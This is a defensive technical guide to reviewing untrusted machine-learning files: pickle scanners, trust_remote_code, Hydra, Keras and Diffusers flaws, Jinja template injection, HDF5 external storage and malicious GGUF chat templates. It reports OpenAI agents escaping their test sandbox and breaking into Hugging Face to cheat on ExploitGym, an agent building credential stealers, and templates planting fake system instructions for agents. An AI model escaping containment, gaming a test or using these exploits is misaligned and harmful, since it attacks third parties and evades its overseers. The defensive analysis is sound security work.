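
PickleScan raised 177 false alarms (25.1%) on the 706 benign files that Hugging Face had either failed to scan or labelled "unsafe". The files were not a random sample, and excluding the 21 labelled "unsafe" lowers the rate to 22.8%.

Suppose that 10 of the 9,544 pickle-based files that Qin and colleagues found on Hugging Face are malicious, and that a scanner catches all 10. With a false-alarm rate of 25.1%, the scanner would also flag about 2,390 harmless files, so only one alert in 240 would be for a malicious file. At DITTO's rate of 0.7%, it would flag about 67 harmless files, and roughly one alert in eight would be for a malicious file.

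DITTO's F1 in this example would be only 0.23, even with the same error rates as on PickleBench, because precision falls when malicious files are rarer. They make up 0.1% of the files here, compared with 9% of PickleBench.

Hugging Face's actual labels gave similar results. Investigating every file marked "caution" or "unsafe" would have meant checking 3,019 files. Only 21 of those were marked "unsafe", and all 21 were harmless.

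Checking an alert takes expertise. Hugging Face's scanner had marked a flair model with more than a million downloads as suspicious. To check the alert, Kellas and colleagues reviewed the pickle's operations by hand, then read flair's source code to confirm that the library needed those operations. If each check took half an hour, 2,390 false alarms would take about 1,200 hours, and 67 would take about 34.

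False alarms matter less to someone reviewing a few files from an AI agent than to a public website, because the reviewer can ask for a new file. The reviewer can therefore use a much stricter scanner.

### What a clean result means

A clean result means the scanner found nothing it recognises as dangerous in the parts of the file it read. The remaining chance that the file is malicious depends on the scanner's miss rate and on how suspicious the file was before the scan. If a reviewer initially puts that chance at 10%, and the scanner misses 3% of attacks, a clean result lowers it to about 0.3%. With a miss rate of 26%, like that of DITTO using GPT-4.1-nano, the chance is still almost 3%.

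These estimates apply only if the file resembles the attacks in the benchmark. Most of PickleBench's malicious files are older than DITTO, so their makers had no reason to evade it. An AI system trying to harm its reviewer might know which scanner the reviewer uses, and neither evaluation measures how well the scanners would work in that case.

People have already made files that get past scanners. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports on two malicious packages on Hugging Face. The person at the security firm ReversingLabs who found them thought they looked more like a test of a new method than an active attack. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models to show that they could evade leading scanners.

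Scanners that look for dangerous function calls may miss files that exploit a memory flaw in the loader, and they do not test how the model behaves when it runs. Even after a clean scan, a reviewer should keep PyTorch's `weights_only` restriction on.

### Converting to a safer format

Converting a pickle to safetensors, which stores only weights, leaves the pickle's instructions out of the new file, but whoever converts it has to load the original first, which can run them. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), a review of the safetensors library, listed the tool for converting PyTorch files as vulnerable to code execution.

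HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* (2024) showed that a malicious model could run code on Hugging Face's public conversion service, because the service loaded files without restrictions. The service loaded a repository's PyTorch file, saved the weights as safetensors and proposed the new file to the repository's owner through an official bot account. Anyone could request a conversion of any public repository.

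The converter ran in a container, but the container probably also held the bot's credentials. An attacker who obtained them could have proposed, in Hugging Face's name, altered models to any repository. HiddenLayer's researchers did not take the real credentials, but they showed in their own test space that a malicious change could persist and affect later users. The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and organisations including Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them.

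An earlier version of Hugging Face's converter called `torch.load` with no restriction, but the current version turns on `weights_only`. Older versions of PyTorch have flaws in that mode, so the converter's safety now depends partly on which version is installed. People who run the script themselves still see a warning that unpickling is "inherently unsafe", with advice to use a hosted service for files they don't trust.

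The script also compares the converted weights with the ones it loaded and rejects a new file that is more than 1% larger than the original. These checks catch conversion mistakes, but they are unreliable if malicious code ran during loading. HiddenLayer's code ran before the size check and disabled it. A reviewer who needs to convert an untrusted pickle should do so in a disposable environment that holds no credentials, and keep only the converted file. Kellas and colleagues note that publishers often leave the old pickle next to the new file, where it can still harm anyone who loads it.

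## Code and settings shipped beside the weights

Saving a model's weights as safetensors avoids pickle's risk of running code on loading, but a working model also needs other parts. These usually sit in neighbouring files, some of which can make the reviewer's machine run code.

### What a safetensors file contains

A safetensors file consists of a header and a block of raw numbers. The first eight bytes give the header's length. The JSON header lists each tensor's name, number format, shape and position in the block.

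Suppose the header lists a tensor with 2 rows and 768 columns of 32-bit numbers, at bytes 0 to 6,144 of the block. Each number takes 4 bytes, so the tensor needs 2 × 768 × 4 = 6,144 bytes. The loader checks that this matches the listed byte range, copies the bytes into a table of that shape and moves on to the next tensor. The list of tensors contains no function names for the loader to look up or call. A crafted file could still do harm by exploiting a bug in the loader, but such a simple format leaves few places for bugs.

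The header can also hold metadata, which Palo Alto Networks describes as a dictionary of text labels and text values. The safetensors loader does not act on this text, but another library might.

A weights file does not record the model's *architecture*, meaning its layers and the calculations they perform. The same table of 2 by 768 numbers could belong to many different networks. A library must build the architecture before it can use the weights, and it normally reads the details from a file named `config.json`. In the safest arrangement, this file contains only the name of an architecture from a fixed list and values such as the number of layers, while all the code comes from the library. Loading the model becomes dangerous when its folder also contains code for the library to run, or when a setting can determine which function the library calls.

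### Python files that a configuration points to

Researchers often publish models with components that no library includes yet, such as a new way of encoding word order. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* explains that they then have to publish Python code with the weights, or every user would have to rewrite the architecture by hand. The study covers about 45,000 repositories with custom code on five model-sharing platforms. Even if all of them were on Hugging Face, they would make up only about 2% of its 2.1 million models. Some are famous, though, and the study gives the Chinese language model DeepSeek-R1 as an example.

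In the Transformers library, an entry in `config.json` can link the model's classes to Python files in the same repository. When a user calls the standard loading function, `from_pretrained`, the library reads this entry and imports the files, which runs their code. This happens before the library reads any weights, so the code runs whatever format the weights are in.

The `trust_remote_code` flag is supposed to prevent this from happening without the user's consent. It is off by default, and if a model needs custom code, loading stops with an error. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, has the same flag. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) reproduces its error message, which names the file "which must be executed to correctly load the model", links to it and gives the setting that allows it to run. PyTorch Hub, which loads models from GitHub,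 has a similar flag, `trust_repo`.

A repository may also contain old scripts and utilities that never run during loading. The empirical study therefore started with the files that the libraries import first and traced the other code those files could reach. A reviewer short of time can do the same, starting with the files named in the configuration and following their imports.

The study also examined more than 600 developer discussions on forums, GitHub and Stack Overflow and found persistent confusion about what running remote code implies.

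### Settings that name a function

Settings files can determine what code runs, even in a folder without any Python files. Hydra, a library maintained by Meta, helps programmers manage complicated settings. Its `instantiate` function reads a class name and arguments from the settings and creates the object. For example, the settings might name `torch.nn.Linear`, PyTorch's class for a simple layer, with 768 inputs and 2 outputs.

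`instantiate` accepts functions as well as classes. If the settings come from an untrusted file, whoever wrote it can make the program import a function and call it with arguments of their choice. These are the same two steps that make pickle dangerous, but here the instructions are in a text file that looks like a list of options.

In January 2026, Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, described this flaw in three libraries:

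| Library | Publisher | Where the library found the settings | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo | NVIDIA | A settings file inside the model archive | Version 2.3.2 (CVE-2025-23304) |
| Uni2TS | Salesforce | `config.json` | Update of July 31, 2025 (CVE-2026-22584) |
| FlexTok | Apple and the Swiss university EPFL | `config.json`, or the metadata in a safetensors file | Update of June 2025 |

Uni2TS and FlexTok load weights only from safetensors files. With FlexTok, the dangerous settings could be inside the safetensors file, in metadata that the safetensors loader ignores. The file was still valid and the loader called no functions, but FlexTok then read the metadata and passed it to Hydra.

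NeMo's flaw had existed since at least 2020. More than 700 models on Hugging Face used NeMo's format in January 2026, including NVIDIA's popular parakeet models. As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no malicious files that exploited any of the three libraries. It had also counted more than 100 Python libraries that models on Hugging Face use, almost 50 of which use Hydra in some way. Using Hydra does not by itself make a library vulnerable, and many of these libraries may use it only for settings that their own developers wrote. But a reviewer can't tell from the format of the weights whether a library passes untrusted settings to Hydra.

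Hydra's developers responded by adding a warning to the documentation and writing a denylist of dangerous functions. The denylist was not yet in a released version in January 2026, and they warn in the documentation that it is incomplete and that users should not rely on it alone.

NVIDIA's fix is stricter. NeMo now looks for every name in the settings that Hydra would act on, including names nested inside other settings, and compares each with an allowlist of packages. It then checks what each name refers to, because Python can often reach the same function by more than one name. Only objects of an expected class, or from an expected part of the code, should pass.

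Hugging Face avoids the problem in its main libraries. The configuration supplies simple values such as numbers and text, and the library passes them to classes that its developers chose in advance.

### Keras layers that contain code

Keras saves a whole model, including the JSON description of its architecture, in a ZIP archive with the extension `.keras`. Most layers are standard, so Keras can rebuild them from their names and settings. But a Lambda layer can wrap any Python expression, and to save one, Keras may store the expression's compiled code in the file.

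Keras has a setting called `safe_mode`, on by default, that refuses to load this stored code. Digregorio and colleagues found that users tend to trust security settings like this one, but two advisories from 2025 show why `safe_mode` did not deserve that trust.

A Keras model file can be dangerous even if it uses only Keras's own functions. After an earlier vulnerability, CVE-2025-1550, the developers restricted model files to functions from Keras's own packages. OSV's *Keras vulnerable to CVE-2025-1550 bypass via reuse of internal functionality* (2025) describes how a file could misuse one of these permitted functions to overwrite files on the user's computer, which in many cases leads to code execution. The flaw affects versions 3.0.0 to 3.10.0 and is fixed in 3.11.0. Allowing whole packages is risky because a large package is likely to contain some function that is dangerous when a stranger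 chooses its arguments.

The second advisory, OSV's *The Keras Model.load_model method silently ignores safe_mode=True* (2025), concerns an older file format (`.h5` or `.hdf5`). Keras handed these files to separate loading code that never checked `safe_mode`, so a Lambda layer could run its code even with the setting on. Version 3.11.3 fixes the flaw, CVE-2025-9905, which affects versions 3.0.0 to 3.11.2. PyTorch's 2025 flaw was similar, since its restricted mode accepted a second kind of file without restricting it.

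According to Keras's documentation, `safe_mode` applied only to the newer format. But the person who reported the flaw asked several colleagues, all security researchers, how they would expect the setting to work with an `.h5` file. None expected Keras to ignore it, even after reading the documentation.

### Consent checks that failed in 2026

Refusing outside code protects the user only if the library applies that refusal every time it could load such code. In 2026, security researchers reported several cases in which Hugging Face's libraries did not apply it.

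| Identifier | Affected versions | Type of flaw | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, with the `kernels` package | A model's configuration could cause code to load without consent | 5.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-44827 | Diffusers before 0.38.0 | The check missed custom code that the loader then ran | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-45804 | Diffusers before 0.38.0 | The repository could change between the check and the load | 0.38.0 |
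| CVE-2026-44513 | Diffusers before 0.38.0 | Three ways of loading a model escaped the check | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-80047 | Transformers 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 | The library saved code to disk before asking for consent | No patch as of September 1, 2026 |

Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes the first flaw. Transformers can download *kernels*, small programs that speed up calculations on graphics processors. The library copied almost every value in a model's configuration, including one that selects a kernel, into its internal settings. A model's author could therefore make the library download and import code without showing a warning, even when `trust_remote_code` was off.

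Version 5.3.0 stops configurations from changing two internal settings and requires consent for any kernel from outside Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto Security would have preferred an allowlist of settings to this two-item denylist.

*CVE-2026-4372* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security traced the flaw to a change in version 4.56.0, so its narrower range is probably right.

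Pluto Security estimates that users downloaded vulnerable versions 232 million times in about six months. That figure greatly overstates the number of machines at risk, because the flaw also required the optional `kernels` package, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Many of those downloads were probably repeat installations by automated systems. Still, the machines with the package tend to be those with expensive graphics processors, where companies run their models and often keep valuable credentials.

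Hugging Face fixed the flaw within ten days of the first report, but users had little way of knowing they needed the fix. The March 4 release notes mentioned a security vulnerability among routine kernel changes but did not give its severity. The CVE appeared 81 days later. Pluto Security published its findings on June 4, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still accounted for about 23% of weekly installations.

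INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes another Transformers flaw, which affected LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. In version 5.2.0, the library read `trust_remote_code` from the model's own configuration and used that value instead of the user's, so the configuration could allow the model's code to run even when the user had not.

The Diffusers flaws all arose because the library checked for custom code while downloading a model, then decided separately which code to import. Zaban and Shani, who found two of the flaws, classify the problem as *time-of-check to time-of-use*, which means a program checks one thing and later uses something that may be different. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Diffusers package* notes that in one case the library returned a fully working model, so the user would have had no sign that anything was wrong. In version 0.38.0, Hugging Face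 moved the check to the point where the library loads the code.

In one variant of CVE-2026-44513, Diffusers ran custom code from a local model folder without the user's consent. The check was part of the download step, which Diffusers skipped when loading from a local folder. This variant is especially relevant to a reviewer who receives a folder from an AI agent.

This fix was also released before the public advisory. Zaban and Shani date the fix, version 0.38.0, to April 30 and the CVE for the race between check and load to May 20, while GCVE's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) gives July 15 as the record's publication date. By either date, a reviewer who waited for a public advisory before upgrading would have run the vulnerable version for weeks after the fix.

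The last flaw in the table is less severe. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026, VU#456290) concerns a feature that lets a model bring its own code for generating text. Transformers downloaded this code to a local cache before asking whether the user trusted it. If the user declined, the code did not run, but the file stayed on the disk.

Transformers put the downloaded Python file in a cache that it imports code from, and CERT/CC warns that loading a trusted model later could import a file left by an untrusted one. The file is harmless if nothing imports it, and anyone who wants to read the code has to download it anyway. CERT/CC does not report any case of this happening. It advises users not to call the affected function, `load_custom_generate()`, on untrusted repositories and to inspect or clear the cache from time to time. Upgrading to version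 5.3.0 fixes the kernel flaw but not this one.

### An AI agent that published credential stealers

On November 24, 2026, a new account on Hugging Face published what looked like a small version of Meta's Llama language model. The files contained a program for stealing credentials and no real weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the security firm JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent was ARTEX, a system for carrying out cyberattacks, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing it.

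Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malicious code ran on the agent's own machine, apparently as a test. As designed, it collected secrets from the machine and posted them to Hugging Face. They included the agent's OpenAI key, a database password and the agent's task list. JFrog learned from this data what had made the model.

The first model carried malicious code in three places: Python files that its configuration pointed to, two pickle files, and a chat template, which is a text pattern that arranges a conversation for the model. PyTorch 2.6 and later block such pickles by default, and Transformers fills in chat templates inside a sandbox. With up-to-date software and otherwise default settings, only the Python files remained a threat, and only if the user turned on `trust_remote_code`.

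Five hours later, the same account, under a new name, published a second model. It had no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Its code searched for the storage folders and database settings of what looked like one particular system for running models. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that anyone else's credentials had been stolen.

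The case shows that an AI agent can now produce and publish this kind of artifact within a working day. The agent was apparently following a person's orders, so the case is not evidence that AI systems attack their reviewers on their own initiative. ThreatRoundup recommends allowing servers that load models to download from Hugging Face but not upload to it, because the stolen data left through an ordinary upload.

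### Consenting before reading the code

A reviewer typically has to decide whether to turn on `trust_remote_code` after a model fails to load. They want to find out whether the model works, the error message includes instructions for continuing, and they may not have opened the Python file yet. If they turn on the flag at this point, they are trusting the code they are supposed to be checking. An automated reviewer may never face this decision, because whoever wrote its loading script may have already turned on the flag to prevent such failures.

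The code is ordinary text, so the reviewer can usually read it before running it. The safe order is to get the files without loading the model, read the configuration and Python files in a plain text viewer, and then decide whether to load the model. According to the empirical study, manual review is impractical for a site with thousands of new models a day, but someone checking a single folder may have only a few short files to read.

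Users who read a model's custom code before agreeing to run it can still run code they haven't read. Their consent applies to all the custom code that the load imports, and that code may change between the reading and the load. Zaban and Shani found a flaw in Transformers that, in some cases, made the library fetch a newer version of the code than the one it had checked. The library printed a warning but ran the code anyway. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the flaw.

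Users can reduce this risk by *pinning* the model, which means naming the exact version to download. Someone reviewing an AI agent's folder can get the same protection by making a copy that the agent cannot alter, then reading and loading only that copy.

Reading the Python files would not have caught an attack that used the kernel flaw, since the malicious code could be in a different repository. The only trace in the model's folder was one line in the configuration, which Pluto Security thinks even a careful reviewer might have mistaken for a performance setting.

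The flag also has no effect on code that users start themselves. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI model and included a script that, when users ran it, installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. The repository had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, though that figure doesn't measure how many people ran the script.

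`trust_remote_code` gives the user a single yes-or-no choice for the whole repository. A more specific choice would be easier to make well. Skops, the library for saving scikit-learn models, lists the object types in a file that are not already trusted, and the user has to approve them by name. Digregorio and colleagues point out that this still depends on the user's ability to judge the list, but a reviewer can look up an unfamiliar name.

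Refusing is the better default, though the 2026 flaws show that a refusal can fail. Pluto Security recommends loading every untrusted model in an isolated environment with no credentials and no outgoing network access, however the flag is set.

Reviewers can often avoid running code shipped beside the weights. If an AI agent has trained a common type of network, the reviewer can ask for a safetensors file and a short list of sizes, then build the architecture with a library they already have. Some models can instead be saved as ONNX, a format that describes a model as a graph of operations from a fixed set and leaves out the original Python code. Many scikit-learn models can't be converted to it. If the agent has invented a new architecture, somebody will eventually have to run new code, and the reviewer should review that code as they would any other untrusted program.

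## Templates, data files and the Hugging Face intrusion

Some programs evaluate parts of datasets, settings files and templates as expressions, so a file that looks like plain data can run code its author chose. An attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 combined this weakness with HDF5 files' ability to point to other files.

### Data that a program evaluates

One function can treat a piece of text as data while another runs it as code. The safer and riskier functions often look alike in a program and usually give the same result on ordinary files.

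| Text in the file | Safer way to read it | Riskier way to read it |
|---|---|---|
| `2+3` | `ast.literal_eval` stops with an error | `eval` returns 5 |
| `!!python/tuple [2, 3]` | `yaml.safe_load` stops with an error | `yaml.unsafe_load` builds a Python object |
| `{{ 2+3 }}` | A template engine inserts it as a value, unchanged | A template engine treats it as a template and produces 5 |

Python's `eval` evaluates any Python expression, including any function calls in it. `ast.literal_eval` accepts only values written out in full, such as numbers, text and lists. It never calls a function that the file names, although a very large or deeply nested input can still crash it. Both return the same list when given the text `[2, 3]`, so a programmer who tests only ordinary files may not notice the difference.

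YAML is a text format that many programs use for settings. Each value can have a *tag* that specifies its type. PyYAML, the usual Python library for YAML, has loading functions that handle tags differently. `yaml.safe_load` builds only basic types such as numbers, text, lists and dictionaries. `yaml.unsafe_load` also accepts tags that name Python classes or functions, which it imports and calls with values from the file, much as Hydra does with its settings. `yaml.load` can behave either way, depending on the loader the programmer passes to it.

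A *template engine* fills in text patterns. Jinja, one of the most common in Python, replaces an expression between double curly brackets with its value, so a shop could use the template `Dear {{ name }}` to write to all its customers. Suppose a customer gives their name as `{{ 2+3 }}`. If the shop's program passes the name to Jinja as a value, the letter begins "Dear {{ 2+3 }}". But if the program pastes the name into the template first, the letter begins "Dear 5", because the customer has written part of the template. Security researchers call this *template injection*. Jinja expressions can do much more than add numbers, so a customer could inject more than a sum.

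An advisory on LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, makes the same distinction. The version published by CIRCL says that the flaw affects only programs that accept the template itself from an untrusted source, and that most programs either use no templates or write their own. The advisory also shows that a template can do harm without running code. If a program gives the template complex objects instead of simple text, the template's author may be able to follow links from those objects to *environment variables*, which are settings that a program receives from the operating system and which often include passwords.

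Programs sometimes evaluate values that people don't usually think of as templates. Jupyter Enterprise Gateway starts notebook sessions on a group of servers. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-364* (2026), it used certain environment variables to fill in a configuration file, and Jinja evaluated any expressions in those variables. Anyone who could set them could run commands on the gateway.

Jinja offers a sandbox that restricts what a template can do, for programs that have to accept other people's templates. CIRCL (2025) lists a flaw in this sandbox, CVE-2025-27516, that let a template's author run any Python code in versions up to 3.1.5. Version 3.1.6 fixes it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1472* (2026) describes another bug that worked whether or not a program used the sandbox, but only if the attacker controlled both the template's file name and its content, as someone who supplies a whole folder does.

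### Files that refer to other files

HDF5, the scientific data format, has a feature called *external raw storage*, which lets an HDF5 file leave a table's numbers in a separate file and record only that file's name and where the numbers are in it. A laboratory could keep ten years of temperature readings in one large file and add a small HDF5 file that describes them. When someone reads the table, the HDF5 library fetches the bytes from the large file and returns them as if they had been in the small one.

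The library does not check whether the named file is private. If the author names a file of passwords on the reviewer's machine, and the program reading the table has permission to open it, the passwords will appear in the table. The library has worked as designed and has run none of the author's code, so a scanner that looks for dangerous function calls would find nothing wrong.

The file's author benefits only if the data gets back to them. A person who opens the file on a laptop would see strange values only on their own screen. An automated service is more exposed if it publishes previews, statistics or error messages. A review process that gives an AI agent feedback on its work is also more exposed, because the feedback may quote the table.

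h5py, a widely used Python library for HDF5, can list the external storage files that a table uses without opening them. A self-contained dataset has none, so a reviewer can reject any file that names one. HDF5 also has other ways to link to outside files, so it is safer still to open the dataset on a machine that holds nothing private.

### The attack on Hugging Face's dataset workers

Hugging Face shows previews of the datasets people publish on its site. Automated programs called *workers* open the datasets and read their first rows, so an untrusted file can reach Hugging Face's servers without a staff member deciding to open it.

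In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the tasks. Hugging Face also concluded that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test.

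Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by a consultancy, gives the number for each day:

| Date | Actions | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Agents take over a third party's code-testing environment and use it as a base |
| July 10 | 1,135 | An agent finds 14 exposed Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset |
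| July 11 | 7,677 | Malicious datasets reveal a worker's files, then run code on workers |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Agents use stolen credentials to reach more internal systems and private data |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Hugging Face cuts off network access, and the recorded activity ends |

OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to July 11–13, so the actions of the first two days were probably mostly preparation. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the 17,600 actions failed.

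On July 11, an agent published a dataset that used HDF5's external raw storage to point to files on the worker. The worker opened those files and returned their contents through the preview service. One file contained the worker's environment variables, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. According to noze, the service's allowlist covered remote addresses but not paths to local files.

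Agents in other test runs then repeated the method. One agent found a separate HDF5 technique that made a worker return a small amount of data from neighbouring memory.

The attack that ran code used a different kind of file, which describes where the pieces of a larger dataset are stored. For each piece, it gives an address, a starting position and a length. Instead of listing thousands of pieces one by one, an author can write a formula for Jinja to calculate. For example, if every piece is 1,000 bytes long, `{{ i * 1000 }}` gives the starting position of piece i.

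The agents put a malicious template where the starting position should have been. Hugging Face wrote in its timeline, as quoted on Hacker News, that its software "wrongly evaluated" the template. According to OpenAI, Jinja was running without its sandbox, so the template could run commands on the worker. An agent first confirmed, without running a command, that the method would work. Soon afterwards, an agent used it to run a command. Agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

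A program could block this attack by rejecting anything but an ordinary number in that field before the file reaches the template engine. Datasets that use formulas would then fail to load, but their creators could write the positions out in full. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for a service that opens strangers' files automatically.

### Two descriptions of the first step

Hugging Face's two accounts of the attack differ on how it began. In its first disclosure, on July 16, Hugging Face wrote that the malicious dataset had abused two ways of running code, a dataset loader that accepts remote code and a template injection. In the summary of its detailed July 27 timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), it described the first method as an HDF5 read that returned local files and the second as the template injection, with both targeting the same loader. Schneier on Security's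 *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces that summary.

The later description is more likely to be right. Hugging Face was still assessing the damage on July 16, and OpenAI also reported that the agent ran no operating-system commands when it obtained the files.

The difference affects what other organisations should fix. Refusing datasets with their own code would not have stopped the attack at the outset, because the HDF5 file contained no code. Someone who read only the first disclosure might think otherwise. The worker exposed its credentials before the agents had run any commands on it, so a security system that watches for unexpected programs would have had nothing to detect at that point.

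### From a worker to the internal network

The agents' access to the workers was serious mainly because it gave them credentials. Code running on a worker could request temporary credentials for the underlying machine from the cloud provider's *metadata service*, which gives a server information about itself. The agents then gained full control of at least one such machine. They also stole the credential of a shared account that, according to noze, had administrator rights on several clusters (groups of servers) because of a configuration mistake. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

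An agent running on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated the template attack on a different worker and obtained that machine's temporary credentials, which gave less access. The agent could read information about the machine, but the cluster blocked its attempts to read stored secrets. Limiting what a worker's credentials allow can therefore contain an attack even after the attacker's code has run.

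The agents downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the test's challenges and solutions. It found no tampering with public models or datasets.

By July 16, Hugging Face had closed the routes into its dataset processing, removed the agents' access and rebuilt the compromised machines. It had replaced the affected credentials and begun replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened the rules for what may run on its clusters. The agents had moved through its systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face improved its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day. According to noze, it also blocked its workers' containers from reaching the metadata service.

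It was hard to establish which credentials the agents had taken. noze reports that a simple search of the logs recovered only 25% of the secrets, because the agents had encoded their traffic. After an incident like this, replacing every credential the affected machine could reach is safer than replacing only those that appear in the logs.

Hugging Face first tried to investigate the intrusion with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, Forlini reports, but they refused much of the work. The investigation involved submitting many real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider. A reviewer who relies on a hosted AI model to examine suspicious files could run into the same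 refusals.

### Chat templates in GGUF files

Model files can contain templates too. A GGUF file, the format llama.cpp reads, normally includes a *chat template* written in Jinja's language. Before each reply, the program running the model uses this template to turn the conversation into the text the model receives. The template mostly adds markers that show who is speaking, but it can add any text. If it adds "Answer in French" to every question, the model will probably answer in French, although the user sees only their question in the chat window.

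A Python program that fills in such a template without Jinja's sandbox could let the template's author run code. C++ programs such as llama.cpp fill in chat templates with a restricted engine that does not use Python, so the usual template injections do not work there. A malicious template can still change the model's instructions.

On November 26, 2026, the Malspark project scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for malicious GGUF files. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the scan found five malicious repositories with a combined 2,428 downloads. The word "Victims" in the title overstates the result, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people.

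*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files, so the scan flagged about one in 45,000 of those. That rate excludes malicious pickles and Python files, as well as any models that Hugging Face had already removed.

Two accounts had published the five models. An account called Mir2k had uploaded two of them, each with a Windows *trojan* (a malicious program hidden inside something that looks harmless) stored after the model's weights. Programs that load GGUF files never read that part of the file, so loading the model did not start the trojan. The chat template contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command for the user to run. Running the command would extract the trojan from the model file and start it.

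The other three models came from an account called timdedid, and their templates targeted AI agents. When the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. An agent with command-line access could have followed that instruction, while a model in an ordinary chat program could only have written about doing so.

Neither attack ran code when the model loaded. Each needed a person or an agent to act on the model's text. Loading an untrusted model in an isolated environment therefore isn't enough if the reviewer then runs a command from its answers on an ordinary computer, or connects the model to an agent that can run commands on a machine with valuable data.

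Researchers had anticipated the method. Düzgün notes that Pillar Security demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF chat templates in July 2025, and that Fogel and colleagues tested such attacks on 18 models and four programs for running them. Some of their templates did nothing until a particular phrase appeared, so a reviewer who tries a few questions could easily miss them.

Reading the template is more reliable than testing the model's answers, because the template is plain text. But the template can change after the review. Mir2k uploaded its models on November 22 and 24 but added the malicious instructions only on November 26. Someone who read the template on November 25 would not have found them, although the trojan was already in the file. As with custom Python code, the reviewer should keep a fixed copy of what they reviewed and use only that copy.

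A malicious model can remain available elsewhere after one site removes it. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29. On that day, one of the malicious files was still available from Ollama, another service that distributes models, where its page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick identified the file by matching its hash to the one Malspark had published.

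A reviewer can avoid a malicious template by replacing it. If the file is a modified version of a well-known model, the original publisher's template will often work, and llama.cpp lets users supply their own template. Malspark offers an open-source tool, gguf-radar, that looks for suspicious templates and hidden data without running the model. It can also write a clean copy of the file without changing the weights. A clean copy does not help if somebody has trained the model to suggest harmful commands.

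## Importing, testing, building and installing source code

Besides reading source code, reviewers usually want to list a package's functions, check it for errors, run its tests or install it. Many tools for these jobs run some of the package's code before they report anything.

### What Python does on import

A *module* is a file of Python code that other code can import. According to Python's *Modules*, a chapter of the official tutorial, a module can contain ordinary statements as well as definitions, and Python executes these statements the first time a program imports the module. Suppose a file called `greeting.py` contains this harmless code:

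```python
print("top level")

def default_name():
    print("default argument")
    return "world"

def register(function):
    print("decorator")
    return function

@register
def greet(name=default_name()):
    print("Hello, " + name)
```

Typing `import greeting` prints "top level", then "default argument", then "decorator". It doesn't print a greeting, because nothing has called `greet`.

The last two lines appear because a function definition is itself a statement that Python executes. Python's *Function definitions* explains that executing the definition does not run the function's body, but does evaluate its default arguments and its *decorators*, which are functions that register or modify the function defined below them. A file that seems to contain only definitions can therefore run any code its author chose.

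Many Python files end with a block that begins `if __name__ == "__main__":`. Python runs this block when someone starts the file as a script but skips it on import. The rest of the file runs in both cases.

A *package* is a folder of modules. It usually has a file named `__init__.py`, which Python runs before any other module in the folder. In the tutorial's example, a package for handling sound, importing `sound.effects.echo` runs `sound/__init__.py`, then `sound/effects/__init__.py`, then `echo.py`. A reviewer who reads only `echo.py` before importing it would run two files they haven't read.

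Code in a module can also run later than the reviewer expects. Python's notes on version 3.15, released on October 9, 2026, describe *lazy imports*, which put off loading a module until the program first uses it. The feature makes large programs start faster and has no security purpose. A reviewer who imports a package and sees nothing happen may not have triggered the package's code yet.

When Python runs a script, it searches the script's own folder before the standard library. If a reviewer saves a checking script in an untrusted artifact's folder, the script may import a file from that folder instead of the standard module of the same name. Reviewers should keep their scripts elsewhere and start Python with the `-I` option. Python's *Command line and environment* explains that this isolated mode leaves the current folder and the user's packages out of the search, and ignores Python's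 environment variables.

### Review tools that import the code

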